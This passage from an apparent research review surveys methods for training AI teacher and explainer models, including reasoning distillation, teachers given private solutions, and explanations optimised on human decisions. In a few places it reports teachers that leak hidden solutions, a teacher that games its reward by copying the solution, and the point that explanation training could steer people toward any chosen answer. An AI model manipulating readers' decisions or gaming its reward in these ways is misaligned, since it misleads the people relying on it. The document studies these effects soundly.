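The individual differences are less reliable than they look, partly because each student gave only one answer per problem. For the 7B student with 17,000 examples, the gap on AIME 2024 (23.3% against 20.0%) is one problem out of 30, and the gap on MATH 500 is four problems out of 500. The results are more persuasive together, because all four comparisons favour the trained teacher, including those with a student much larger than the teacher. On a separate coding benchmark, however, the 7B student did slightly better with the DeepSeek-R1 material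 (36.1 against 34.6).

A comparison with another 7B teacher gives more direct evidence on whether solving and teaching are different skills. Cetin and colleagues trained that teacher the usual way, by rewarding correct answers, and used its reasoning to prepare a fresh 7B model for its own reinforcement learning. The fresh model ended at 38.6, below the 40.8 it reached with no preparation. It reached 43.9 when GPT-4.1-mini first tidied the reasoning, and 50.5 with explanations from the teacher trained to explain. The two teachers differed both in their reward and in whether they had the solution, so the reward may not explain all of the difference in scores.

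The trained teacher also worked without further training on a new task, the countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Students that learned from its explanations of countdown solutions beat the roughly 51% reached by a model trained directly on the game with reinforcement learning.

Removing parts of the reward had the expected effects. Without the divergence penalty, the teacher learned to repeat the solution, and students trained on its output scored 34.1, down from 39.2 before training. Without the minimum and maximum terms, explanations grew to almost twice the length of the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning, and students scored 47.4. Every experiment kept the term for the student's grasp of the solution, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from that term and how much from making each step plausible.

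Some evidence supports the reward as a whole. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had the teacher write 16 explanations for each problem and ranked them by reward. They then trained one student on all the top-ranked explanations, another on all the second-ranked ones, and so on. The correlation between the students' scores and the rank of their training material was above 0.89. The top-ranked set alone produced 90% of the gain that students got from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The reward therefore predicted how much students would learn, at least from explanations not yet optimised to score well on it.

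The method needs a correct solution for every training problem. It also doesn't measure learning while the teacher trains, because the student that supplies the reward does not change. Other students learn from the finished explanations only after the teacher has been trained.

### Knowing the answer is not enough

The same explanation can suit one student and not another. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired 11 teacher models with 5 students. Each teacher wrote solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, and each student trained separately on each teacher's solutions. Results varied considerably across the 55 pairings, so the best teacher may depend on the student.

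Much of the 2026 work on this problem uses on-policy distillation. The student attempts a question, a teacher assigns a probability to each token of the attempt, and the student shifts its own probabilities towards the teacher's. In the self-distillation version, the teacher is the same model with the solution added to its prompt. This teacher provides token probabilities rather than a written explanation, but the difficulty is the same one Cetin and colleagues faced, because the teacher is given a solution that the student won't have at test time.

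*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that showing a teacher model the solution can improve its own accuracy but leave its students less accurate than a baseline. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 76.4% of 725 competition problems at least once in eight attempts. It solved 95.9% with the full solution in its prompt and 99.4% with only a plan of the solution. Students trained by either of these assisted teachers scored 56% on a later competition, compared with 66% for the baseline. Some students wrote phrases such as "the given solution" when they had not been given one.

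Du and colleagues examined what such a teacher recommends when it has a private outline of the solution. They found places where the teacher disagreed strongly with the student and let the teacher write the next few words. Within 16 tokens, 507 continuations referred openly to the outline, while 64 showed signs of correcting a mistake.

*PAST* (2026) proves that the failure can be complete. Suppose a student must write a string of $T$ binary digits and passes only if all the digits are the same.

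1. The student picks each digit by a fair coin flip, so it passes with probability $2^{1-T}$, or 1 in 512 for ten digits.
2. The teacher gets to read the student's whole attempt in advance. It takes the last digit of that attempt and recommends the same digit at every position, so on its own it always passes.
3. The student never knows its last digit while writing the earlier ones. Across many attempts, the teacher recommends 0 and 1 equally often at every point.
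4. The student already chooses 0 and 1 equally often, so it learns nothing.

Extra information can also become less useful as models improve. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compared the continuations a model chose with and without access to the solution, starting from points where its reasoning had gone wrong. Access to the solution raised the success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 57.4% to 63.1%. The rate rose by 0.7 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and fell by 1.2 points for an 8-billion-parameter model, but only the gain for the smallest model was reliable.

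Prompting a teacher model to think about what its student lacks may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026), language models were shown a simulated learner's route through a network and then revealed one link that the learner might not know. Most models already chose much as an ideal teacher would. When asked to first list the links that the learner probably didn't know, the models produced sensible lists, but this did not reliably improve what they taught.

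### Preparing a teacher for a particular student

One remedy is to keep the teacher close to the student, as Cetin and colleagues' penalty does. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) describes Pedagogical RL, a method by Chakraborty and colleagues that multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a learnability score. The score drops when the teacher's reasoning contains steps that a fixed student model gives low probability, and one setting controls whether the average across steps or the least likely step counts for more.

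Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026), in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, give this approach a theoretical basis. They ask which teacher would push the student in the direction that most increases the student's own expected reward. One that would do so is

$$\pi_T^*(a\mid h)=\frac{1}{Z(h)}\,\pi_S(a\mid h)\,\exp\!\big(A(h,a)/\beta\big)$$

where $h$ is the text so far, $a$ is a possible next token and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The advantage $A$ is how much better the student would do after $a$ than after its usual choice, given that the student has to finish the problem by itself. This ideal teacher behaves like the student but leans towards the steps that the student can turn into success. A brilliant step that the student cannot follow up has no advantage.

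Estimating $A$ directly would take many attempts from every point, so Ardywibowo and colleagues instead reward the teacher for its own correct answers and penalise it for diverging from the student. They train a single model in both roles at once, which their guarantee does not cover. The method matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a mathematics benchmark while generating a thirteenth as much text. A version that also rewarded the student's own correct answers scored 4.2 points higher.

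Penalising all surprise has an obvious drawback, since a student learns little from steps it could already predict. Du and colleagues therefore give most weight to guidance of intermediate surprise. Where teacher and student disagree strongly, they measure the student's average surprise $L$ at the teacher's next few words and weight the guidance by

$$w=\frac{L}{\beta}\,e^{\,1-L/\beta}$$

which peaks at 1 when $L=\beta$ and shrinks towards 0 on either side. An audit of about 15,000 continuations supported the idea. Useful guidance was most common at intermediate values, while 91% of the most surprising continuations leaked the private information. They also restrict what the teacher can see to the steps that the student has already reached and the ones immediately after. Together, these changes raised the share of competition problems solved within eight attempts to 72.5%, which is 6.7 points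 above ordinary self-distillation.

Another approach gives the teacher practice with the student's work. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut off a student's solutions partway through and trained a 4-billion-parameter teacher to continue from there, even when the work contained mistakes. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the teacher to solve problems from the beginning. Neither teacher saw the solutions.

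| | Teacher trained to solve from the start | Teacher trained on the student's partial work |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher solving alone | 61.6% | 60.2% |
| Teacher continuing the student's work | 54.2% | 56.7% |
| Student after distillation | 39.4% | 41.3% |
| Student after distillation with handoffs | 45.4% | 47.7% |

The figures are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks for a student with 1.7 billion parameters. In a handoff, the teacher briefly takes over the student's attempt at a point where the teacher would stop to reconsider but the student would not. In both conditions, the teacher that was better at solving problems was less effective at teaching. Ma and colleagues report that their full method beat standard distillation by 8.3 points, but about 6 of those points come from the handoffs, which help either teacher, and about 2 from the teacher's preparation. The prepared teacher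 also helped a smaller student whose work it had never practised on, but it beat the strongest alternative by only 1.2 points.

Ma and colleagues reward the teacher when its own final answer is right, so the student's accuracy is not part of the reward. *Sherpa* (2026) has a teacher talk with a simulated student and sets the teacher's reward to the student's success rate after the conversation minus the student's success rate without it.

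## Training explanations on human decisions

A student model can answer as many questions as training requires, but people are slower, cost more and get tired. One way to manage with few human decisions is to keep the explanations fixed and learn only which one to show. The system then compares a handful of options instead of the endless explanations a language model could write for a single case.

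### Choosing among ready-made explanations

*Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (Yeung, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) used fixed rules to choose explanations. People predicted how an image classifier would label handwritten Japanese characters, and after each round the system explained the kind of case they had predicted worst. When the explanations included typical examples, people's predictions improved more than with randomly picked explanations, although results varied widely between people. The rule made little difference when the explanations were only heat maps of influential pixels. The study measured how well people predicted the classifier's labels (simulatability) rather than whether they made correct decisions.

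Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, used the quality of people's own decisions as the reward. Their players took part in Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question gives four or five clues, from the most obscure to the easiest. The words appear one at a time, and a player can interrupt at any point to answer. An AI's current best guess was always on screen. At the start of each question, a selector decided which of these extras to add:

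- other likely answers, with the AI's confidence in each
- similar questions from the AI's training data
- highlights on influential words, in the question or in the similar questions
- advice on whether to answer now or wait

Some extras only make sense together, which left 20 combinations. A correct answer earned 0.3 points halfway through a question and 0.05 at the end, because early answers are more likely to beat an opponent.

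The selector had to try combinations to find out which ones helped, but every bad choice lost the player points. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines. For each combination, the selector predicted the player's score from the question, the AI's confidence and the player's record. It then favoured combinations that had a high predicted score or that it had tried too rarely to predict reliably.

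Twenty trivia enthusiasts played 144 questions in a tournament, and twenty crowdworkers played 60 questions alone. In both groups, players with the selector scored higher than those who saw every extra, a random mix, or only the advice on when to answer. Enthusiasts with the selector also beat the AI playing by itself. Crowdworkers with the selector roughly matched the AI and scored only slightly higher than those who saw every extra. Among the enthusiasts, the selector took about 60 questions to reach a stable ranking of the extras, with question highlights first. The crowdworkers stopped at 60 questions, which may be one reason they gained less. Each of the five conditions had only about four crowdworkers, so one or two strong players could have put a condition ahead.

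### Learning from past decisions

Zana Buçinca, who led the earlier experiments with plates of food, took a different approach with another team in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024). They trained a policy on a fixed record of past decisions so that the system would not have to experiment on people once it was in use.

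The record comes from 142 people who chose which of two exercise programmes suited a fictional person. One fictional man, for example, wanted to become more flexible, and participants chose between a programme with pilates and yoga and one with running and rope skipping. A simulated AI recommended the right programme three times out of four. People got no help, an explanation alone ("pilates supports flexibility goals"), a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. The researchers largely randomised which kind of help people got.

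The policy chose a kind of help based on five facts:

- whether the person scored high or low on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking
- which of four considerations decided the case (for example, safety)
- whether the AI was right
- how well the person had done on similar cases
- how well the person had done on three questions at the start

These facts define 64 possible situations. For each situation $s$ and kind of help $a$, the researchers estimated a value $Q(s,a)$. When only immediate accuracy counts, each recorded decision changes the estimate as follows:

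$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big(r-Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. $Q$ therefore moves towards the share of correct decisions, and the policy picks the kind of help with the highest $Q$. The record held 3,408 assisted decisions, about 13 for each of the 256 pairs of situation and help.

Two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, tested the policy. The percentages below come from a revised manuscript of the study, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues' *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024).

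| Experiment and need for cognition | AI alone | People who always saw a recommendation and explanation | People helped by the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, high | 71% | 67% | 75% |
| First, low | 71% | 65% | 70% |
| Second, high | 73% | 69% | 75% |
| Second, low | 73% | 67% | 77% |

The policy beat constant recommendations in all four groups. In two of them (the high group in the first experiment and the low group in the second), people also did significantly better than the AI alone.

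Much of the policy's gain came from withholding help when the AI was wrong. The policy had information on when the AI was wrong, a simplification that Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Because there were only two options, this information revealed the correct answer, so a program that had it could get every case right without a person. The experiments are good evidence that people decide better when a system hides bad advice, but they do not test whether a system can recognise bad advice from its own confidence, as it would have to in practice.

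The policy also treated people differently depending on their need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the policy often gave people low in this trait the button instead of withholding help. In the original data, they had pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so giving them the button was almost the same as withholding help.

A second policy, trained to raise people's scores on later questions they answered without help, worked less reliably. It beat the accuracy policy on those questions only for people low in need for cognition, and only in the first experiment.

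The study has since appeared in a journal. A 2026 announcement from Harvard's engineering school describes two experiments with the same numbers of participants as the earlier version, so the journal version appears to report the same data and should not count as a replication.

### Training the explainer itself

A selector cannot improve the explanations it chooses from. Shu and colleagues trained a language model to write better explanations, using a method they call HD-RL. Their main task was the one described earlier, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a short Reddit post.

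1. The researchers collected 2,260 posts from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-5.4 summarised each one and wrote a new post of about the same length from the summary, with instructions to sound like a real Reddit user.
2. Three commercial language models wrote explanations for 60% of the posts. Each explanation was a list of two to six hints beginning "Look for", with no verdict. The researchers kept the two most different explanations of each post.
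3. Volunteers on a public website read a post with one of its explanations, judged who had written it, and then learned the answer.
4. The researchers trained a decision simulator on about 21,000 of these judgements.
5. Qwen 3.6, a language model with 27 billion parameters, wrote explanations for another 25% of the posts. The simulator predicted how readers would respond, and reinforcement learning adjusted Qwen to write explanations that led to more correct predicted responses.

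The remaining 15% of posts were for the final experiment. Each original post and its AI rewrite stayed in the same portion.

The volunteers in step 3 were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. They correctly identified 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI ones.

### The decision simulator

A whole language model trained on so few judgements could memorise them, so the researchers kept Qwen's weights frozen. They ran each post and explanation through Qwen and used the 5,120 numbers in its final layer as a summary. They then trained five small neural networks to predict from these numbers how likely a reader was to answer "AI", and the simulator averaged the five predictions.

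The researchers tested the simulator on unfamiliar posts using log loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the choices people actually made. The simulator scored 0.57, and a version given only the posts scored 0.67. People answered "human" about 60% of the time for both kinds of post, and predicting a 60% chance of "human" every time would also score about 0.67. The posts alone were therefore almost no help in predicting readers' choices, and nearly all of the simulator's predictive ability came from the explanations.

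The simulator also had to predict which of two explanations for the same post would make people more accurate. It ranked 64.1% of pairs correctly, with half credit for ties in people's accuracy, and 72.4% of pairs where people's accuracy differed by at least 25 points. Each explanation had only about four judgements, so some of the observed differences were due to chance, and even a perfect simulator would have ranked some pairs incorrectly.

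### The reward and the penalties

Let $q$ be the simulator's predicted probability that a reader of post $x$ and explanation $e$ gives the right answer $y$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(x,e,y)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\gamma\,\mathrm{len}(e)\big]$$

The second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, with $\beta=0.04$. The third penalizes each token by $\gamma=0.001$, so adding 100 tokens has about the same effect on the objective as a fall in $q$ from 60% to 54%.

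The logarithm does not change which explanation of a given post earns the highest reward, but it gives more weight to cases where readers are likely to make the wrong decision. Raising $q$ from 10% to 20% adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.12.

The researchers optimised this objective with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Some other methods train a second model to predict how much reward to expect for each post. GRPO instead has the explainer write several explanations of the same post, eight in this case, and compares them with one another. In its standard form, explanation $k$ gets the advantage

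$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

where $r_k$ is its reward. Training makes explanations with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A difficult post therefore does not count against the explainer, because all eight explanations face the same difficulty.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes much of the extra weight that the logarithm gives difficult posts. Ignoring penalties, if four explanations have a $q$ of 10% and four have a $q$ of 20%, the better four each get an advantage of 1. They would get the same advantage if the values were 80% and 90%. Shu and colleagues did not compare the logarithm with a reward equal to $q$ itself, which they list as a limitation.

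The explainer never receives the right answer, so to earn a high reward it has to infer from the post who probably wrote it and then write hints that lead readers to that conclusion. Developers could use the same method to steer readers towards any other answer by putting that answer in place of $y$. Shu and colleagues note that Li and Yin (2024) had already used learned models of human behaviour to alter explanations and move people towards chosen decisions.

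### The randomised experiment

In the final experiment, 1,277 people made 14,789 judgements of 678 new posts. Each person was randomly assigned to one of seven conditions. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for differences among readers and among posts.

| What readers saw with the post | People | All posts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81 | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
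| Explanations from untrained Qwen | 60 | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| Untrained Qwen, prompted with examples of helpful and misleading explanations | 38 | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% |
| Qwen trained on people's preferences | 97 | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen trained on its own accuracy | 326 | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| Qwen trained on a language model's decisions | 350 | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| Qwen trained on people's decisions (HD-RL) | 325 | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

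Readers with no explanation answered "AI" for about 45% of both AI-written and human-written posts, so they could not tell them apart. Readers with HD-RL's explanations answered "AI" for 61% of the AI-written posts and 33% of the human-written ones. Accuracy therefore improved on both kinds of post, whereas simply answering "AI" more often would have lowered it on human-written posts. The gain was smaller than the simulator had predicted, but HD-RL's lead over every other condition was far larger than chance would explain.

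The preference-trained model learned from 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations. People preferred its explanations 62.2% of the time, but decision accuracy was only 2.8 points higher than with untrained Qwen and 3.8 points higher than with no explanation.

The preference data help explain why. When people chose between an explanation that pointed to an AI author and one that pointed to a human author for an AI-written post, they chose the correct one 50.8% of the time, so their choices gave almost no information about which explanation was right. They favoured longer explanations when the lengths differed by more than 50 words, choosing the longer one 58.7% of the time.

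The model trained on its own accuracy wrote an explanation and then a verdict. It earned 1 point for a correct verdict and lost 1 point for a wrong one. Its verdicts on test posts were right 85.6% of the time. Readers saw only the explanations and were right 54.7% of the time, so the explanations did not convey most of what the model could detect.

In one AI-written example, a student asks for help building a computer processor and mentions a scholarship that depends on good grades. The explanation from the model trained on its own accuracy directed readers to "emotional vulnerability and personal stakes", which suggest a human author. The preference-trained model's explanation went further, calling such details "typical of human writers". HD-RL's explanation pointed to "carefully balanced disclaimers" and a smooth progression from difficulty to justification to emotional conclusion.

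Shu and colleagues also tested the method on short speeches from the US Congress, which people had to attribute to a Democrat or a Republican. In 4,787 trials on new speeches, estimated accuracy was 50.7% with the speech alone, 51.2% with explanations from a prompted but untrained model, and 61.7% with HD-RL. This makes it less likely that the method depends on some peculiarity of AI-written posts. The replication had no preference-trained or own-accuracy condition, so the evidence comparing the rewards comes only from the Reddit task.

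People were randomly assigned, but the seven conditions did not all run on the website at the same time, so the groups may have included different kinds of visitors. They did behave differently, with people who saw only the post judging about 18 posts each and people who saw HD-RL's explanations judging about 12. Some groups were also small. Timing alone seems unlikely to explain why HD-RL beat every other kind of explanation by more than 12 points on AI-written posts, but the exact size of its advantage is less certain than the narrow statistical ranges suggest.

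### Better reasons or a disguised recommendation

Shu and colleagues measured how often the hints implied a verdict by having GPT-5.4 classify which kind of author each explanation suggested, without seeing the post. The model used word lists drawn from a sample of explanations, with words such as "typo" and "slang" for human authors and "balanced" and "polished" for AI. For AI-written posts, 81.4% of HD-RL's explanations suggested an AI author, compared with less than 40% for every other method.

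This difference may account for most of the gain on AI-written posts. In the judgements that volunteers made before training, they were right about 65.3% of AI-written posts when the explanation suggested an AI and 37.3% when it suggested a person. If those rates carried over and nothing else about the explanations mattered, HD-RL's readers should have been right about

$$0.814\times 65.3\%+0.186\times 37.3\%\approx 60\%$$

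of AI-written posts. They were right about 60.8%. The close match may be partly luck, since the rates came from different explanations and readers, and posts that attract AI-related hints may also be easier to recognise. Still, the calculation leaves little of the gain for anything beyond the direction of the hints.

GPT-5.4's classification also resembles the leakage tests described earlier, in which a recipient sees an explanation without the case. Someone who ignored the AI-written posts and followed the verdicts the explanations implied would have been right about 81.4% of the posts. This is well above readers' accuracy, so the explanations revealed more about the correct verdicts than readers used.

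People may follow an AI's recommendation even when they see only its explanation. In Buçinca and colleagues' first experiment, when the AI was wrong, people chose the wrong exercises 72% of the time if they saw only an explanation, compared with 63% if they also saw a recommendation. The explanation named an advantage of one set of exercises, so people could easily infer which set the AI favoured.

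HD-RL can be read more favourably, since a hint can give away the answer and still point to a real sign of AI writing. In the experiment, successful explanations of AI-written posts more often mentioned broad requests, hedging and balanced contrasts, while successful explanations of human-written posts more often mentioned grammatical slips and loosely connected sentences. Readers can check such features against the post. They may have done so and found the hints convincing, or they may have taken a word like "balanced" as a sign of AI writing without checking the post.

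The study cannot separate these possibilities because no condition showed readers the model's verdict without an explanation. Testing people on new posts without explanations, as is done with student models, would also have helped show whether they had learned what to look for. The available data give little sign of such learning. Accuracy barely changed as people judged more posts (p = 0.17), although that estimate pools all seven conditions.

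A training reward could also account for the recommendation from the start. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, which Shu and colleagues describe as training a language model to extract information that complements an existing recommendation. Under such a reward, hinting at the recommendation again should earn nothing, because the recipient already has it. An insurance handler who has seen the AI's recommendation to pay a claim would gain more from a note that one receipt is dated after the fire.

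## Whether model students can stand in for people

Shu and colleagues spent four months collecting the 21,000 human judgements used to train their decision simulator. A language model could make that many judgements much faster. Whether it could replace the volunteers depends on which facts about people a training reward must reflect.

### Level, ranking and direction

A stand-in can match people's level of accuracy, deciding correctly about as often as they do. It can match their ranking, so that the kinds of explanation that help it most also help people most. It can also match the direction of their responses, so that when an explanation of a particular case changes slightly, the stand-in's accuracy rises or falls as people's would.

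Training depends most on direction, because the explainer learns by comparing several explanations of the same case. Suppose an insurance handler could receive any of three notes about one claim. The figures are invented and give the handler's chance of ruling correctly with each note.

| Note | People | Stand-in A | Stand-in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out a conflicting receipt | 70% | 95% | 58% |
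| Lists the documents | 62% | 90% | 62% |
| Argues for payment | 54% | 85% | 66% |

Stand-in A is far more accurate than people, but training on its decisions would still favour the note that helps people most. Stand-in B has the same average accuracy as people but would push the explainer towards the worst note. A stand-in that matches people's average accuracy can even be worthless. A program that flipped a coin would come close to the 51.3% that Shu and colleagues' volunteers scored, but its answers would contain no information about the explanations.

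Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition under which a stand-in's errors do no harm. Let $h_i$ be people's average score with explanation $i$ and let $m_i=h_i+\epsilon_i$ be the stand-in's. The stand-in puts two explanations in the same order as people whenever

$$|\epsilon_i-\epsilon_j|<|h_i-h_j|$$

Model students have been compared to miscalibrated thermometers, which can still order temperatures correctly if their errors are similar. Model students are most likely to order explanations correctly when the explanations have very different effects on people. But training mostly compares explanations that the same model wrote about the same case, and their effects may differ by only a few points.

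For a small amount of training with the usual drift penalty, the effect on people is approximately

$$\Delta\,\text{human accuracy}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\beta}\,\operatorname{Cov}_e\big(m(e),\,h(e)\big)$$

Here the reward $m(e)$ is the stand-in's chance of deciding correctly with explanation $e$, and $h(e)$ is people's chance. The covariance is over the explanations the starting model would write for the case. An error in the stand-in's chance that is the same for every explanation doesn't affect the covariance. If the covariance is zero, training doesn't help people, and if it is negative, training makes their decisions worse. A stand-in can rank types of explanation correctly on average over thousands of cases and still have a covariance near zero within each case.

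### Do stand-ins rank explanations as people do?

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a separate machine-learning model, which they call an agent, for each type of explanation. Each agent receives the information a participant would see and learns from labelled examples to give the right answer. Its accuracy on new examples shows how much usable information the explanation contains, so the agent serves a similar purpose to the ideal reasoner in Guo and colleagues' framework.

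The researchers compared agents with people on several tasks. In one, participants judged whether increasing an input would increase a model's output. In another, they judged whether someone had filled gaps in the model's training data with average values. Twenty participants saw each type of explanation. The types included SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs, and explanations from a GAM, a simple model that adds up a separate effect for each input.

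| Task | What recipients saw | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of increasing an input | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Faulty training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agents identified the explanations that gave people a large advantage, although the agents' accuracy was much too high to serve as an estimate of people's. They were less informative about small differences. On the first task, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse, though people's difference could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to ignore small gaps between agents and to use the method to choose which explanations to test on people. *ConSim* (2025)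 similarly treats language models as a cheap approximation that can justify a human study but not replace it.

Other researchers prompt language models to act as participants. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven models repeat a study in which people rated explanations of an app's predictions and then predicted the app's outputs. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions about which explanations were better, but results varied across models and depended on whether a model had access to its earlier answers.

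Kenny and colleagues tested 14 language models on adaptations of five human studies. In one of those studies, 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a classifier's training data. They did best with a display that combined information about the data and the classifier, and worst with information about the classifier alone. For 12 of the 14 models, the ranking of the displays correlated positively with the human ranking, but only five of the correlations had uncertainty ranges entirely above zero. With just three displays, a random ranking would correlate positively half the time, so a positive result from any one model is weak evidence.

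Pruthi and colleagues checked their student models against people. Thirty crowdworkers, in three groups, each read 60 film reviews. For 40 of them, they saw the classifier's output and highlights on the words that had supposedly influenced it. They then guessed the output for the other 20 without highlights. People who had studied random highlights guessed correctly 75% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had studied highlights based on the classifier's attention weights and 68% for those who had studied highlights from LIME. None of the differences was statistically significant.

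The human result does not support the student models' ranking, in which attention came first, but it is not strong evidence against it either. If the groups were equal in size, each made about 200 guesses, and two equally good groups of that size could easily differ by up to 9 points by chance. The student models' gains from attention highlights were mostly 1 to 3 points, too small for this study to detect.

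Model stand-ins can also disagree with one another. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares two of them on reading-comprehension questions. One, a GPT-5-mini judge, read an explanation of a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. The other, a student with 3 billion parameters, was trained on the model's answers and explanations, then predicted new answers without seeing explanations. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions for two of the three models whose answers were explained.

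| Explanation | Llama 3 8B: judge | Llama 3 8B: student | Mistral 7B: judge | Mistral 7B: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the most influential sentence | +16.9 | −1.0 | +9.9 | 0.0 |
| Reason written after the answer | +3.2 | +0.5 | +2.8 | +4.3 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +15.3 | +18.4 | +3.3 |

Quoted sentences helped the judge considerably but didn't help the student. One likely reason is that the judge's prompt left out the passage, so a quotation could give the judge facts that the student already had. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, however, quoted sentences added only 3.9 points for Llama 3, although reasoning written before the answer still ranked first.

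For each type of explanation, the researchers also calculated how well the gains on the two tests correlated across models. The correlation was strongest for reasoning written before the answer, and weak or negative for quoted evidence. Each correlation uses only six values, from three models and two overlapping measures of accuracy, so the exact pattern is unreliable. The paper does not show how closely either test's results would match results from people.

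### Training on a stand-in's decisions

Rankings only show how a stand-in responds to explanations that already exist. To test a stand-in as the source of the reward, Shu and colleagues repeated their training with a language model in place of the volunteers. They prompted Qwen 3.6 to read the same posts and explanations and answer "AI" or "Human", trained a decision simulator on its 21,263 answers, and kept the rest of the method the same.

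| | Volunteers' decisions | Qwen's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on human-written posts | 61.2% | 86.5% |
| Correct on AI-written posts | 41.2% | 66.4% |
| Correct overall | 51.3% | 76.4% |
| New readers' accuracy after training on these decisions | 63.8% | 55.2% |

Qwen was about 25 points more accurate than people on both human-written and AI-written posts, and like them it answered "human" too often. Because the gap was about the same for both kinds of post, it would cancel out in a comparison between them. But training compares explanations of the same post, so the uniform gap did not make Qwen a good source of reward. Readers scored 51.2% with explanations from untrained Qwen. Training on Qwen's decisions raised that by 4 points, and training on people's decisions raised it by 12.6.

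Shu and colleagues suspect that Qwen could already recognise AI writing. A reader with that ability can often get the answer from the post, whatever the explanation points out. Standard GRPO may have made the problem worse. It rescales the rewards for each post, so a rise from 97% to 98% in Qwen's chance of being right can count as much as a far larger one. Much of the explainer's training could then go towards trivial differences.

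The explanations fit this account. For the AI-written post about building a computer processor, the explainer trained on Qwen's decisions pointed readers to "emotional vulnerability" and conversational fillers such as "honestly", which most people take as signs of a human author. A reader that can already recognise AI writing may not be misled by these cues, so training on its decisions would do little to stop the explainer from using them.

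This is the most direct evidence against using a model in place of people, because the comparison changed only the source of the decisions and measured the effect on new readers. But it tested only one capable model, Qwen, with a very simple prompt. The researchers did not try to make Qwen as ignorant or as easily misled as a volunteer.

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, got a slightly more encouraging result with a much weaker stand-in. They asked people yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Moscow Kremlin could fit inside Disneyland, before and after showing them a model's explanation. Five people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The researchers define an explanation's human utility by how that answer changed:

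- useful if it was wrong before the explanation and right afterwards
- not useful if it was wrong afterwards
- unsure if it was right both times, since people may not have needed the explanation

Across three models, only 18% of explanations were useful and 35% were not useful. The most accurate model did not write the best explanations. T5-large answered 67% of the questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 60%, but people answered correctly after reading 56% of T5-large's explanations and 74% of GPT-3's.

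The researchers noticed that useful explanations also helped people answer related questions, such as whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. They turned this into an automatic score, GEN-U, by having one small model answer the related questions without the explanation and another answer them with it. Each related question scores

$$g=\begin{cases}1 & \text{right only with the explanation}\\ 0 & \text{right both with and without it}\\ -1 & \text{wrong with the explanation}\end{cases}$$

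and GEN-U is the most common value of $g$. An explanation therefore gets no credit for questions that the model could already answer.

GEN-U's correlation with human utility was 0.227, compared with 0.035 for whether the explaining model had answered correctly. Both figures are Theil's U, the share of uncertainty about one variable removed by knowing the other. Joshi and colleagues consider 0.227 still low for a training reward.

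They still used it as one to train T5-large. Useful explanations rose from 15.06% to 17.01%, and those that were not useful fell from 44.10% to 40.20%. People's majority answers after reading the explanations were right 59.8% of the time, up from 55.9%, while T5-large's own accuracy dropped by 2 points. The improvements for people were small. The test set had about 458 questions, so training produced roughly 9 more useful explanations and 18 fewer that were not useful, and chance could account for changes of that size.

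### Why models and people respond differently

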